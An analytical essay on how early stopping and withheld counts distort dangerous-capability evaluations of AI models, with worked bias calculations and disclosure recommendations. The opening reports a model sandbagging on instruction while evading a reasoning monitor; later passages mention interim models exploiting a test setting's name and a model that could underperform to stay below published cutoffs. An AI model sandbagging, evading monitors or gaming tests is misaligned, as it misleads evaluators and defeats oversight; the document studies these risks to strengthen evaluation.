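A model's score in an inexpensive first stage can be too low because of chance, but also because of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had sandbagged. The same monitor flagged nearly all such questions for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

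OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can follow an instruction to do this, but not that it would do so unprompted. In a staged evaluation, a model would need to sandbag only on the first test, because a low score there would end the evaluation. A 16-point drop is several times the standard error, so a confidence interval or a correction for early stopping would not protect against it.

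### Rules that change after the results

The corrections that average over all stopping stages require the stopping rule in force at the time. Google's framework is hard to translate into such a rule, because it says that the company "may" run light versions of its tests and that experts assess the risk "as needed". As with the nonbinding futility rules in the draft ICH guideline, nobody can calculate the truncated distribution from these terms.

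Google also says that it may update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense, because an alert that goes off for every new model is no longer useful as a warning. But a score that has just crossed a threshold is likely to be too high, which would make a new threshold based on it too high as well.

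When a model with a true success rate of 48% crosses a 50% alert threshold by luck on a 100-question test, it scores about 53% on average. If the company then moves the threshold 5 points above the observed score, to 58%, the new threshold is 10 points above the model's true rate. Repeating the test with fresh questions before moving the threshold would avoid most of this problem.

Thresholds are also changing at the other companies. Anthropic lists changes since its previous risk report to its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI describes its thresholds for the new Critical biology tests as preliminary. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. Announcing a change is better than making it silently, but the date also matters, because some calculations are valid only if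 the company set the threshold before it saw the model's score.

OpenAI gives some of this timing for the two biology tests it retired, saying that it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra. One of the old tests asked the model to find the one protein among five candidates that binds to a target. Transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had learned from the name of a setting in the test environment that exactly one candidate was right. This flaw is a convincing reason to retire the test, and because Astra itself scored 0%, retiring it did not make OpenAI's results look better.

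### What reporting standards ask for

Outside organisations have begun to compare these disclosures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which tests developers run and which details they publish. For one Google model, it lists the cyber capability levels that Google tested for and the scope of the tests. The model had crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

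One of the tests behind that verdict used eight challenges to cover four key skills, so each challenge was worth 12.5 percentage points. With one attempt per challenge and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know how small this test was.

STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is more specific about statistics. It asks developers how many items they tested and how these relate to the full set, how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the score is. It also asks what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, which is the closest it comes to a stopping rule. A developer could report all of this for the tests it ran without disclosing an expensive test that it planned but skipped.

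The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, deals with staging directly. AI companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development. They must describe and justify these points in their safety framework. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the code's full standard of rigour, which requires valid and reproducible results.

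Signatories' reports to the EU's AI Office include at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show that a model misunderstood the task or refused to try it, but are far too few to estimate a success rate. The public may see only a summary of the report, so readers outside the AI Office could learn an evaluation's verdict without learning why it ended.

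## Calculation: stopping repeated attempts at a task

Many benchmarks give a model several attempts at each task because it may solve the task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers can save compute by stopping the attempts early on some tasks. They apply the stopping rule to each task separately, so one benchmark score can include hundreds of early stops.

UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a feature of Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, that can stop repeated attempts at a task. Before each attempt, Inspect calls a function written by the testers to determine whether to run or skip it. The first use case AISI lists is skipping the remaining attempts at a task once the model has got it right, or wrong, several times. The testers have to choose the exact rule. optstop uses the same feature but stops based on the precision of the estimate.

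The figures below for this rule and for stopping at the first success are original calculations, not taken from Inspect's documentation. They assume that attempts at a task are independent and have the same probability of success.

### Stopping when the first three attempts agree

Suppose testers plan ten attempts at each task but stop after three if those three all succeed or all fail. They report the share of successes among the attempts made. A task therefore scores 0% if the first three attempts fail and 100% if they succeed, the same score it would get if the seven skipped attempts had all had the same result as the first three.

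Let $p$ be the true success rate on the task. A full run of ten attempts would give $p$ on average, so the bias comes entirely from the skipped attempts. With probability $p^3$ the first three attempts succeed. A share $1-p$ of the skipped attempts would have failed, which makes the score too high by $0.7(1-p)$ on average. With probability $(1-p)^3$ the first three fail, and the score is too low by $0.7p$ on average. Together,

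$$\text{bias} = 0.7\left[p^3(1-p) - (1-p)^3p\right] = 0.7\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

| True rate | Average reported rate | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 4.9 |
| 20% | 13.3% | 6.4 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 95.0% | 4.9 |

The rule pushes scores away from 50%. The error peaks at 6.7 percentage points, when the true rate is 21%. As a proportion of the true rate, however, it is largest when successes are rare. If a model would succeed in only one of ten attempts, that attempt is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the testers see the success only if it is among the first three. For very rare successes, the reported rate is therefore about three tenths of the true one.

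More tasks do not help. With 200 tasks at a true rate of 10%, the standard error of the reported score is 0.7 points, so a typical 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 6.3%. Requiring five attempts to agree instead of three raises the average score to 7.0%, but the testers then need 7.0 attempts per task instead of 4.9. For $m$ agreeing attempts out of $n$ planned, the bias is

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)p(1-p)\left[p^{m-1}-(1-p)^{m-1}\right]$$

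Some evaluations count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 65% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. Under the agreement rule, that chance falls to 27%, because testing stops if the first three attempts all fail.

A related measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the standard estimator for $n$ attempts with $c$ successes:

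$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This estimator is unbiased if the testers fix $n$ beforehand, but the agreement rule makes $n$ depend on the results. For $k=3$ and a true rate of 10%, the correct value is 27.1%, but the estimator averages 12.8%. Three early failures fix a task's score at zero, while a task with one early success usually goes on to ten attempts, and the later failures lower its score.

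### Averaging over tasks or pooling the attempts

The size of the bias depends on how the testers combine the results. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect by default averages the attempts at each task and then averages across tasks, which gives the biased figures above. Testers can switch off the first step, which makes the score total successes divided by total attempts.

For equally hard tasks, this *pooled* rate is almost free of bias. Let $N$ be the number of attempts at a task and $S$ the number of successes. *Wald's identity*, named after the mathematician Abraham Wald, is

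$$E[S] = p\,E[N]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions. It holds for the same reason that the errors cancel in a pool of stopped and completed trials: the testers decide on each attempt before they see its result. Under the agreement rule, $E[N] = 3 + 21p(1-p)$. At a true rate of 10%, that comes to 4.89 attempts and 0.489 successes per task, a ratio of exactly 10%. The pooled rate from a real benchmark is a ratio of totals, not of these long-run averages, but with 200 tasks the remaining bias is only about 0.03 points.

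Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and pooling gives more weight to tasks with more attempts. Under the agreement rule those are the tasks of middling difficulty, where the first three attempts often disagree. Take equal numbers of tasks at 10% and 50%, so that the true mean is 30%. The mean of the task averages is $(5.0+50.0)/2 = 27.5\%$, while the pooled rate is about

$$\frac{0.1\times 4.89 + 0.5\times 8.25}{4.89+8.25} = 35\%$$

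If no task has a true rate above 50%, and there are enough tasks to keep chance errors small, the true value is between these two summaries. A reader who has both would at least know the range it falls in.

The first three attempts give an unbiased estimate for any mix of tasks, because the testers always make them. The estimate is the share of successes among those three attempts, averaged over tasks. The Rao-Blackwell method can also use the later attempts. It gives a task that ran to ten attempts with $s$ successes a score of $(s+7)/24$, and tasks that stopped after three keep their score of 0 or 1. With 200 tasks that each have a 10% success rate, this lowers the standard error only slightly, from 1.22 points to 1.18, while ten attempts at every task would have given 0.67.

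### Stopping at the first success

Testers who want to know whether a model can do something at all may stop as soon as it succeeds. Suppose they allow at most 20 attempts at a task. If the model first succeeds on attempt $N$, dividing successes by attempts gives $1/N$, and if it never succeeds the result is zero. The average is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{20} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

| True rate | Average reported rate | Runs with no success |
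|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 82% |
| 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 69% | almost none |
| 90% | 95% | almost none |

At a true rate of 10%, one run in ten succeeds on the first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%. Those runs alone bring the average estimate to 10%, and runs that succeed later raise it further.

The 12% of runs without a success give an estimate of 0%, which is too low. Even a model with a true rate of 14% would fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time.

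This rule does no harm if the testers report the share of tasks that the model solved within 20 attempts. Attempts after the first success could not have changed that share, so it is the same as a full run would have given. The testers make a mistake if they use the same data to calculate a success rate per attempt.

Pooling again removes almost all the bias when many tasks are equally hard. But when difficulty varies, it gives the hardest tasks the most weight, because they take the most attempts. With equal numbers of tasks at 10% and 50% success rates, the true mean is 30%, but the pooled rate is about 17% and the mean of the task averages is 47%.

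### Haldane's estimator

Stopping after a set number of successes keeps the standard error roughly proportional to the frequency being estimated. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), Haldane considered counting 1,000 blood cells to find the frequency $p$ of one type. If the type is common, the result might be 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes require. If it is rare, the result might be 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which can't be clearly distinguished from 2%. Counting until about $100(1-p)$ cells of that type have turned up gives a standard error of about a tenth of the true frequency.

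If $N$ attempts produce the $r$-th success, the ordinary rate $r/N$ is too high on average. Haldane's *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) proves that

$$\hat p = \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

is unbiased. To see why, apply the Rao-Blackwell method to the first attempt, scored as 1 or 0. Once we know that the run ended at attempt $N$, we know that the last attempt was a success, and that the other $r-1$ successes were equally likely to fall anywhere among the first $N-1$ attempts. The chance that the first attempt was one of them is $(r-1)/(N-1)$. In the earlier coin example, where the third tail came on toss 12, this gives a rate of tails of 2/11, or 18%, instead of 25%.

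When $r$ is 1, the run ends at the first success, so the estimate is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% if it fails. (The formula gives 0/0 when $N=1$.) Testers could get the same estimate by giving the model one attempt at each task.

No cleverer formula can avoid this. If $g(n)$ is the estimate after a first success on attempt $n$, being unbiased at every $p$ requires

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} g(n)\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 1$$

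and the only solution is $g(1)=1$ with every other value zero. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) uses the same kind of argument for the logarithm of $p$, with a more useful result. The only unbiased estimate there is $-(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1})$, which uses the whole waiting time. Converting it back to a success rate brings in bias again.

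Waiting for more successes makes Haldane's estimator practical. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, gives a bound on its variance for $r \ge 3$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \le \frac{p^2(1-p)}{r-2+2p}$$

If testers stop at the fifth success and the true rate is 10%, the estimate's standard deviation is at most 5.3 points, and the test takes 50 attempts on average. At a true rate of 1%, the standard deviation is at most 0.57 points, but the test takes 500 attempts on average. Testers who can't run that many may set a maximum number of attempts. If they reach it with fewer than $r$ successes, they can report successes divided by attempts, and the combined procedure is still unbiased.

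### Which errors hide a dangerous capability

| Stopping rule | Summary | All tasks at 10% | Half at 10%, half at 50% (true mean 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three agree | mean of task averages | 5% | 27.5% |
| First three agree | pooled | 10% | 35% |
| First success, at most 20 attempts | mean of task averages | 25% | 47% |
| First success, at most 20 attempts | pooled | 10% | 17% |

In a test for a dangerous ability, the most worrying entries are those below the true mean. The agreement rule with Inspect's default averaging halves the score on tasks that the model solves a tenth of the time. Such rare successes worry Pilditch, who points out that even one success in many attempts shows a different kind of capability from consistent failure. Pooling after first-success stopping also understates the average rate on a mixed benchmark, although it looks like the more careful calculation.

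Averaging over tasks after first-success stopping overstates the rate, sometimes severely, which makes comparisons with a fixed ten-attempt test of an older model meaningless.

Testers can make the agreement rule safer by stopping after three successes but never after three failures. The bias is then $0.7p^3(1-p)$, which is never negative. The average score is 10.1% at a true rate of 10% and 54% at a true rate of 50%. However, hard tasks almost always take all ten attempts, so the saving comes from easy tasks.

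### What a reader could correct from an Inspect log

Inspect's log of an evaluation can contain enough information to correct these errors. The fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* include the planned and completed numbers of attempts, the method of combining repeats, and each attempt's score, task and repeat number. Under the agreement rule, a reader can use these to average the first three attempts at every task. Under the first-success rule, a reader can average only the first attempt at each task to get an unbiased estimate of the mean success rate, and can also calculate the share of tasks the model solved within any number of attempts up to 20.

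This requires a log of the individual attempts, and testers can turn that detail off. Results are harder to correct when the log keeps only the combined score for each task. For example, a task average of 20% after the agreement rule must come from ten attempts, but without their order nobody can tell whether one or both successes came in the first three.

The log also includes a summary of the early stops. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* defines this summary as containing the name of the stopping program and a list of every skipped attempt. The reason for a skip is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the stopping rule, although testers can add it as extra information. The log can also record the exact version of the evaluation code and whether it had uncommitted changes, so a reader with access to the code may be able to find the rule there.

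A published average is much less useful than the log, even if the developer states the rule. Suppose the agreement rule produced an average of 5.0%. That figure is correct if the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, but it is about half the true mean if every task has a true rate of about 10%. Depending on the mix of tasks, the true mean could be anywhere from 4.6% to 10.1%, even with so many tasks that sampling error is negligible.

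## Calculation: what a reader can infer when only the verdict is reported

Some developers report only a verdict, such as "below the threshold", without even an average score. A small invented test shows how much information a reader loses with each number the developer withholds. The figures are original calculations that assume attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

### An invented two-stage test

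Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model succeeds at a dangerous task more than 10% of the time. It gives the model 20 attempts. If at most 2 succeed, it stops and reports "below the threshold". Otherwise it runs 80 more attempts and reports "below the threshold" only if at most 10 of all 100 attempts succeed.

The first stage saves a lot of work on weak models. If the true success rate is 5%, the test stops early 92% of the time and takes 26 attempts on average. But a model with a true rate of 20%, twice the threshold, can also stop the test early. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 successes in its first 20 attempts add up to

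$$0.012 + 0.058 + 0.137 = 0.206$$

so the developer reports this model as below the threshold in 21% of tests after only 20 attempts. A fixed test of 100 attempts would make the same mistake 0.6% of the time.

The model averages 1.6 successes, a rate of 8%, in tests that stop early. It averages 20.6% in tests that continue and 18% over all tests.

| True rate | Tests that stop early | Average score, early stops | Average score, all tests | Coverage of exact 95% interval, early stops |
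|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 21% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 94% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 29.4% | 78% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 0% |

The average score after an early stop hardly depends on the model's true success rate, because the test stops early only if the score is 10% or lower. Among tests that stop early, a model that succeeds 40% of the time scores much like one that succeeds 20% of the time.

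The last column uses the *exact* interval, which comes from the binomial distribution, because the usual normal approximation would give an interval of zero width after 0 successes. The exact interval runs from 0% to 16.8% after 0 successes, from 0.1% to 24.9% after 1, and from 1.2% to 31.7% after 2. For a model with a true rate of 20%, only the interval after 0 successes misses the true rate, and 6% of early stops have 0 successes. The interval therefore contains the true rate in 94% of early stops, even though the score is wrong by 12 points on average, because the interval is very wide. Coverage is much worse for more capable models, but their tests seldom stop early.

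### Correcting the score when the developer reports the count

Cancer researchers have long used a design of this form, Simon's two-stage design, in which a small trial stops if too few of the first patients respond to the drug. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, compared the corrections available for this design. The table applies two of them to the invented test after an early stop.

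| Successes in 20 | Naive | Bias-adjusted (Whitehead) | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 12.4% | 100% |

The 100% is the conditional maximum likelihood estimate, which compares an early stop only with other early stops. If $r = p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success, the probability of exactly 2 successes among tests that stopped early is

$$\frac{190\,r^2}{1 + 20\,r + 190\,r^2}$$

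This increases with $p$ up to $p = 1$. The more capable the model, the more likely it is that a test that stopped early had the highest count the rule allows. So after 2 successes, the best-fitting rate is 100%.

That answer is useless. A model with a true rate of 90% would stop the test early less than once in a million billion tests, but the conditional method doesn't take this into account. A rate of 100% also fits the data only slightly better than much lower rates do. If the true rate were 20%, 66% of early stops would have 2 successes and so get a corrected estimate of 100%, and the average corrected estimate across all early stops would be 68%.

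Porcher and Desseaux decided against using the conditional correction after an early stop, because it makes little sense when the cutoff is small. If the cutoff is zero, they point out, every early stop has the same result, so no estimate can be unbiased among early stops. The same is true with a cutoff of 2. Suppose we assign the estimates $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ to the three possible counts. For their average among early stops to equal $p$ at every success rate, we need

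$$(1+r)\,(g_0 + 20\,g_1 r + 190\,g_2 r^2) = r\,(1 + 20\,r + 190\,r^2)$$

Two polynomials that agree for all positive $r$ agree everywhere. But at $r=-1$ the left side is 0 and the right side is −171, so no such estimates exist.

Whitehead's correction is more sensible, but it raises the 10% only to 12.4%. A reader who has the count learns more from the exact interval than from any corrected score.

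### Withholding the count

Now suppose the developer discloses the rule and says that testing ended at the first stage, but not how many attempts succeeded. The reader knows only that the count was 0, 1 or 2. The probability of that is

$$\Pr(\text{early stop}) = \sum_{x=0}^{2}\binom{20}{x}\,p^x(1-p)^{20-x}$$

which falls as the true rate rises and reaches 5% at a rate of 28.3%. At 95% confidence, the reader can therefore exclude rates above about 28%.

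Readers who had the count could set a lower upper limit on the rate in most cases. The same one-sided calculation would exclude rates above 13.9% after 0 successes and above 21.6% after 1. After 2 successes, the limit would be 28.3%, the same as without the count, because a reader who has only the verdict must assume the least reassuring result that the rule allows.

Tarima and Flournoy's method for measuring the information in the stopping stage gives the size of this loss. If the true rate is 20%, learning whether the test stopped early gives a reader about as much information as the results of 9 separate attempts, while the developer ran at least 20.

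### Withholding the rule

A reader who has only the verdict can't rule anything out, because the developer might have required 0 successes in 20 attempts or accepted any result short of 20 successes. The table shows what a reader who knows that testing ended after 20 attempts could infer under several possible rules. The last column gives the posterior mean of the success rate, using a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely and so has a mean of 50%.

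| Stops and reports "below" if at most | Rates the reader can exclude at 95% confidence | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 succeed | above 13.9% | 5% |
| 2 of 20 succeed | above 28.3% | 9% |
| 5 of 20 succeed | above 45.6% | 16% |
| 10 of 20 succeed | above 69.8% | 27% |
| 19 of 20 succeed | above 99.7% | 48% |

The posterior mean depends on the stopping rule as much as the confidence limit does. The likelihood principle makes the rule irrelevant only for a reader who has the data. When the developer withholds the count, the reader observes only the verdict, and the likelihood is the probability of reaching that verdict. That probability is a sum over all the results that the rule counts as "below", so a different rule gives a different likelihood.

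A Bayesian who doesn't know the rule also needs a prior over the possible rules. Suppose she thinks the developer was equally likely to use a cutoff of 2 or 19, whatever the model's ability. Before she sees any results, her probability of the verdict "below" is 3/21 under the strict rule and 20/21 under the lax one. The verdict is therefore partly evidence that the test was easy to pass. It raises her probability for the lax rule from 50% to 87%, and her mean estimate of the success rate is then 43%.

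### Withholding the stage

Either stage of the invented test can end in the verdict "below the threshold", but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. A score of 10% from 2 successes in 20 has an exact interval of 1.2% to 31.7%, while the same score from 10 successes in 100 has a fixed-sample interval of 4.9% to 17.6%.

The difference remains when the developer withholds the counts. If the reader knows that the test ran to 100 attempts and ended with "below", she can exclude rates above about 13%, since a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of that outcome. If the test stopped early with the same verdict, the limit is 28%. A reader who doesn't know when the test stopped has to use the 28% limit.

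She can't average the two limits either, because the mix of stages depends on the success rate she is trying to learn. If a model's true rate is 10%, about 85% of its "below" verdicts come from the first stage. If the true rate is 20%, a "below" verdict wrongly clears the model, and 99% of these verdicts come from the short first stage. She can't see this if the report omits the stage.

### Low scores and high scores

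Under the opposite rule, the developer stops and reports "above the threshold" if at least 6 of the first 20 attempts succeed. With a true success rate of 20%, 20% of tests stop early this way, and their scores average 33%. The average score over all tests is 22%.

| Rule after 20 attempts | Tests that stop early | Average score, early stops | Average score, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if at most 2 succeed | 21% | 8% | 18% |
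| Stop if at least 6 succeed | 20% | 33% | 22% |

The errors are about the same size, but stopping on high scores is the more cautious rule because it overstates a dangerous ability instead of understating it.

The cautious direction depends on what the test measures. If a developer tests a safeguard by counting how many harmful requests the model refuses, a high score is reassuring, so stopping early because the refusal rate is high would overstate the protection.

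### Several tests, one report

All these limits assume that the developer ran one test and reported it. If it ran the first stage five times on the model with a 20% success rate, using fresh attempts each time, at least one run would end in "below" 68% of the time. A reader who knew there had been five runs, but saw only a favourable one, could exclude only rates above about 36%, instead of 28%. If she doesn't know how many runs there were, she can't set any limit. Economists have studied this problem as a game between a sender who holds evidence and a receiver who has to act on it. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who can prove each result it discloses, but not that it has disclosed them all. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) lets the sender drop observations while the receiver doesn't know how many there were.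 *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes the receiver's naive belief, which takes the disclosed results at face value, from a posterior that allows for hidden ones. The naive belief would be justified only if the developer disclosed how many relevant tests it ran and someone outside the company could check that number.

### The least a developer must disclose

Different inferences require different facts. For the invented test, assuming it is the only one, the minimum is:

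| What the reader wants | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| How often the procedure clears a model with a given success rate | the full rule, with no results |
| A limit on the success rate after a verdict | the full rule and the verdict; the stage can tighten the limit |
| The naive estimate, or a Bayesian analysis with the reader's own prior | successes and attempts |
| The conditional estimate | successes, attempts, the stage and the first-stage cutoff |
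| An estimate adjusted for the overall bias | successes, attempts, the stage, the first-stage cutoff and the planned size of the second stage |

The full rule here includes the number of attempts in each stage and both cutoffs. A developer can cover every row by reporting the rule, the stage at which it stopped and the counts, which takes two sentences: "We planned 20 attempts, with 80 more if at least 3 succeeded, and a final limit of 10 successes in 100. We stopped after 20, of which 2 succeeded." The developer doesn't need to choose a correction, because readers can apply whichever one they prefer.

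Cancer researchers already report much of this. Grayling and Mander (2020), in *Two-stage single-arm trials are rarely reported adequately*, reviewed 425 published trials that used Simon's design. Of these, 87% stated the planned size of the first stage and 82% its cutoff, but only 55% gave the final cutoff. Reporting was weakest for the 110 trials that stopped at the first stage, of which only 70 gave an estimate for the main outcome and 40 gave a confidence interval. None reported adjusting the estimate for the design, but this matters less than the missing results, since the standard unbiased estimate would have been the same as the naive one. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that reports of trials stopped for futility often gave vague reasons for stopping or none.

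Grayling and Mander also conclude that the published estimates were too low. This needs care because they reanalysed only trials that had reached the second stage, and compared the published estimates with ones that are unbiased over all trials. Among trials that continue past a futility look, the naive estimate tends to be too high. For drugs at the highest response rate that the designs treat as uninteresting, Porcher and Desseaux calculated that the naive estimate was too high by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the unbiased estimate by 8.4 points, when the second stage was slightly larger or smaller than planned. Readers can resolve such a disagreement themselves only if the trial reports include the cutoff and the counts.

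Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 AI benchmarks. Their records include a field for a link to a *preregistration*, a plan filed before the test, but it was empty for every benchmark. Plans may have existed, but readers had none to compare with the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports on dangerous capabilities from three leading AI developers. They found that none of the reports stated concretely which results would have overturned its conclusions.

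### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of dangerous-capability tests private. A description of a biological weapons task could help someone carry it out. But developers can report "2 of 20" and the cutoff without revealing anything about how to do the task.

Publishing the numbers could still carry other risks. Criminals might use a count just below the cutoff to choose which model to try, and a future model that had learned the cutoff from published reports could underperform by just enough to stay below it. Developers can reduce the second risk by publishing the rule only after testing, and by changing the tasks and the cutoff for the next model.

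When details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. For a staged test, the independent party would need to see the rule, the stage and the counts, and could then publish an upper limit on the success rate without publishing the count. It would also need access to the developer's testing logs. Otherwise, like Lou's receiver, it would see only what the sender chooses to show.

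A developer can also prove that it fixed the rule in advance without revealing the rule before testing. It first publishes a cryptographic *hash* of the plan, a short code that anyone can compute from the text but that doesn't reveal it. When the developer later releases the plan, readers can check that the code matches. The plan should include a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could work out the cutoff by trying the few plausible values.

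### Cost

Reporting the counts takes almost no extra work, because the developer already needed them to apply its rule. McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to add little work to a rigorous evaluation, and when they wrote sample answers, many items took only a few sentences. One of those items is whether the developer set its score thresholds before or after running the test.

A developer that withholds the count needs more attempts for its verdict to be as informative. Suppose none of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the developer reports this, readers can exclude success rates above 13.9%, instead of only those above 28.3% from the verdict alone. The developer would have to run 61 attempts in the first stage, with the same cutoff of 2 successes, for readers to exclude rates above 10% from the verdict alone.

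Running the other 80 attempts after a low score would be expensive, but the developer can disclose where it stopped without running them. Readers can accept that it had good reasons to stop and still want to know how few attempts it had run.

### Rules that nobody can fix in advance

Evaluators often decide whether to continue only after reading transcripts, finding a bug or talking to experts, and no numerical cutoff captures all of that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers studies with human participants, suggests a partial remedy. Researchers set numerical limits in advance for problems such as high dropout or suspicious answers, and crossing a limit can trigger a review as well as a halt. The guidelines apply this to data quality, but a developer could do the same with scores by committing to a review whenever at most 2 of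 20 attempts succeed, then publishing both that rule and the review's outcome.

That still leaves the final decision to judgement, so nobody can calculate how often the procedure would clear a dangerous model. But if the developer reports every attempt, readers can use the counts to calculate the betting interval from the section on AI benchmarks, which is valid however the developer decides to stop. After 2 successes in 20 attempts, it runs from 0.4% to 41%, compared with 1.2% to 31.7% for the exact interval. The betting interval is wider because it doesn't depend on knowing the stopping rule, but it still excludes success rates above 41%.

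A reader who has only the verdict has no such fallback. The verdict's likelihood is the probability that the developer would reach it, and even the developer can't calculate that probability if the decision rested on unrecorded judgement. Readers therefore need the counts more when a rule is harder to fix in advance.
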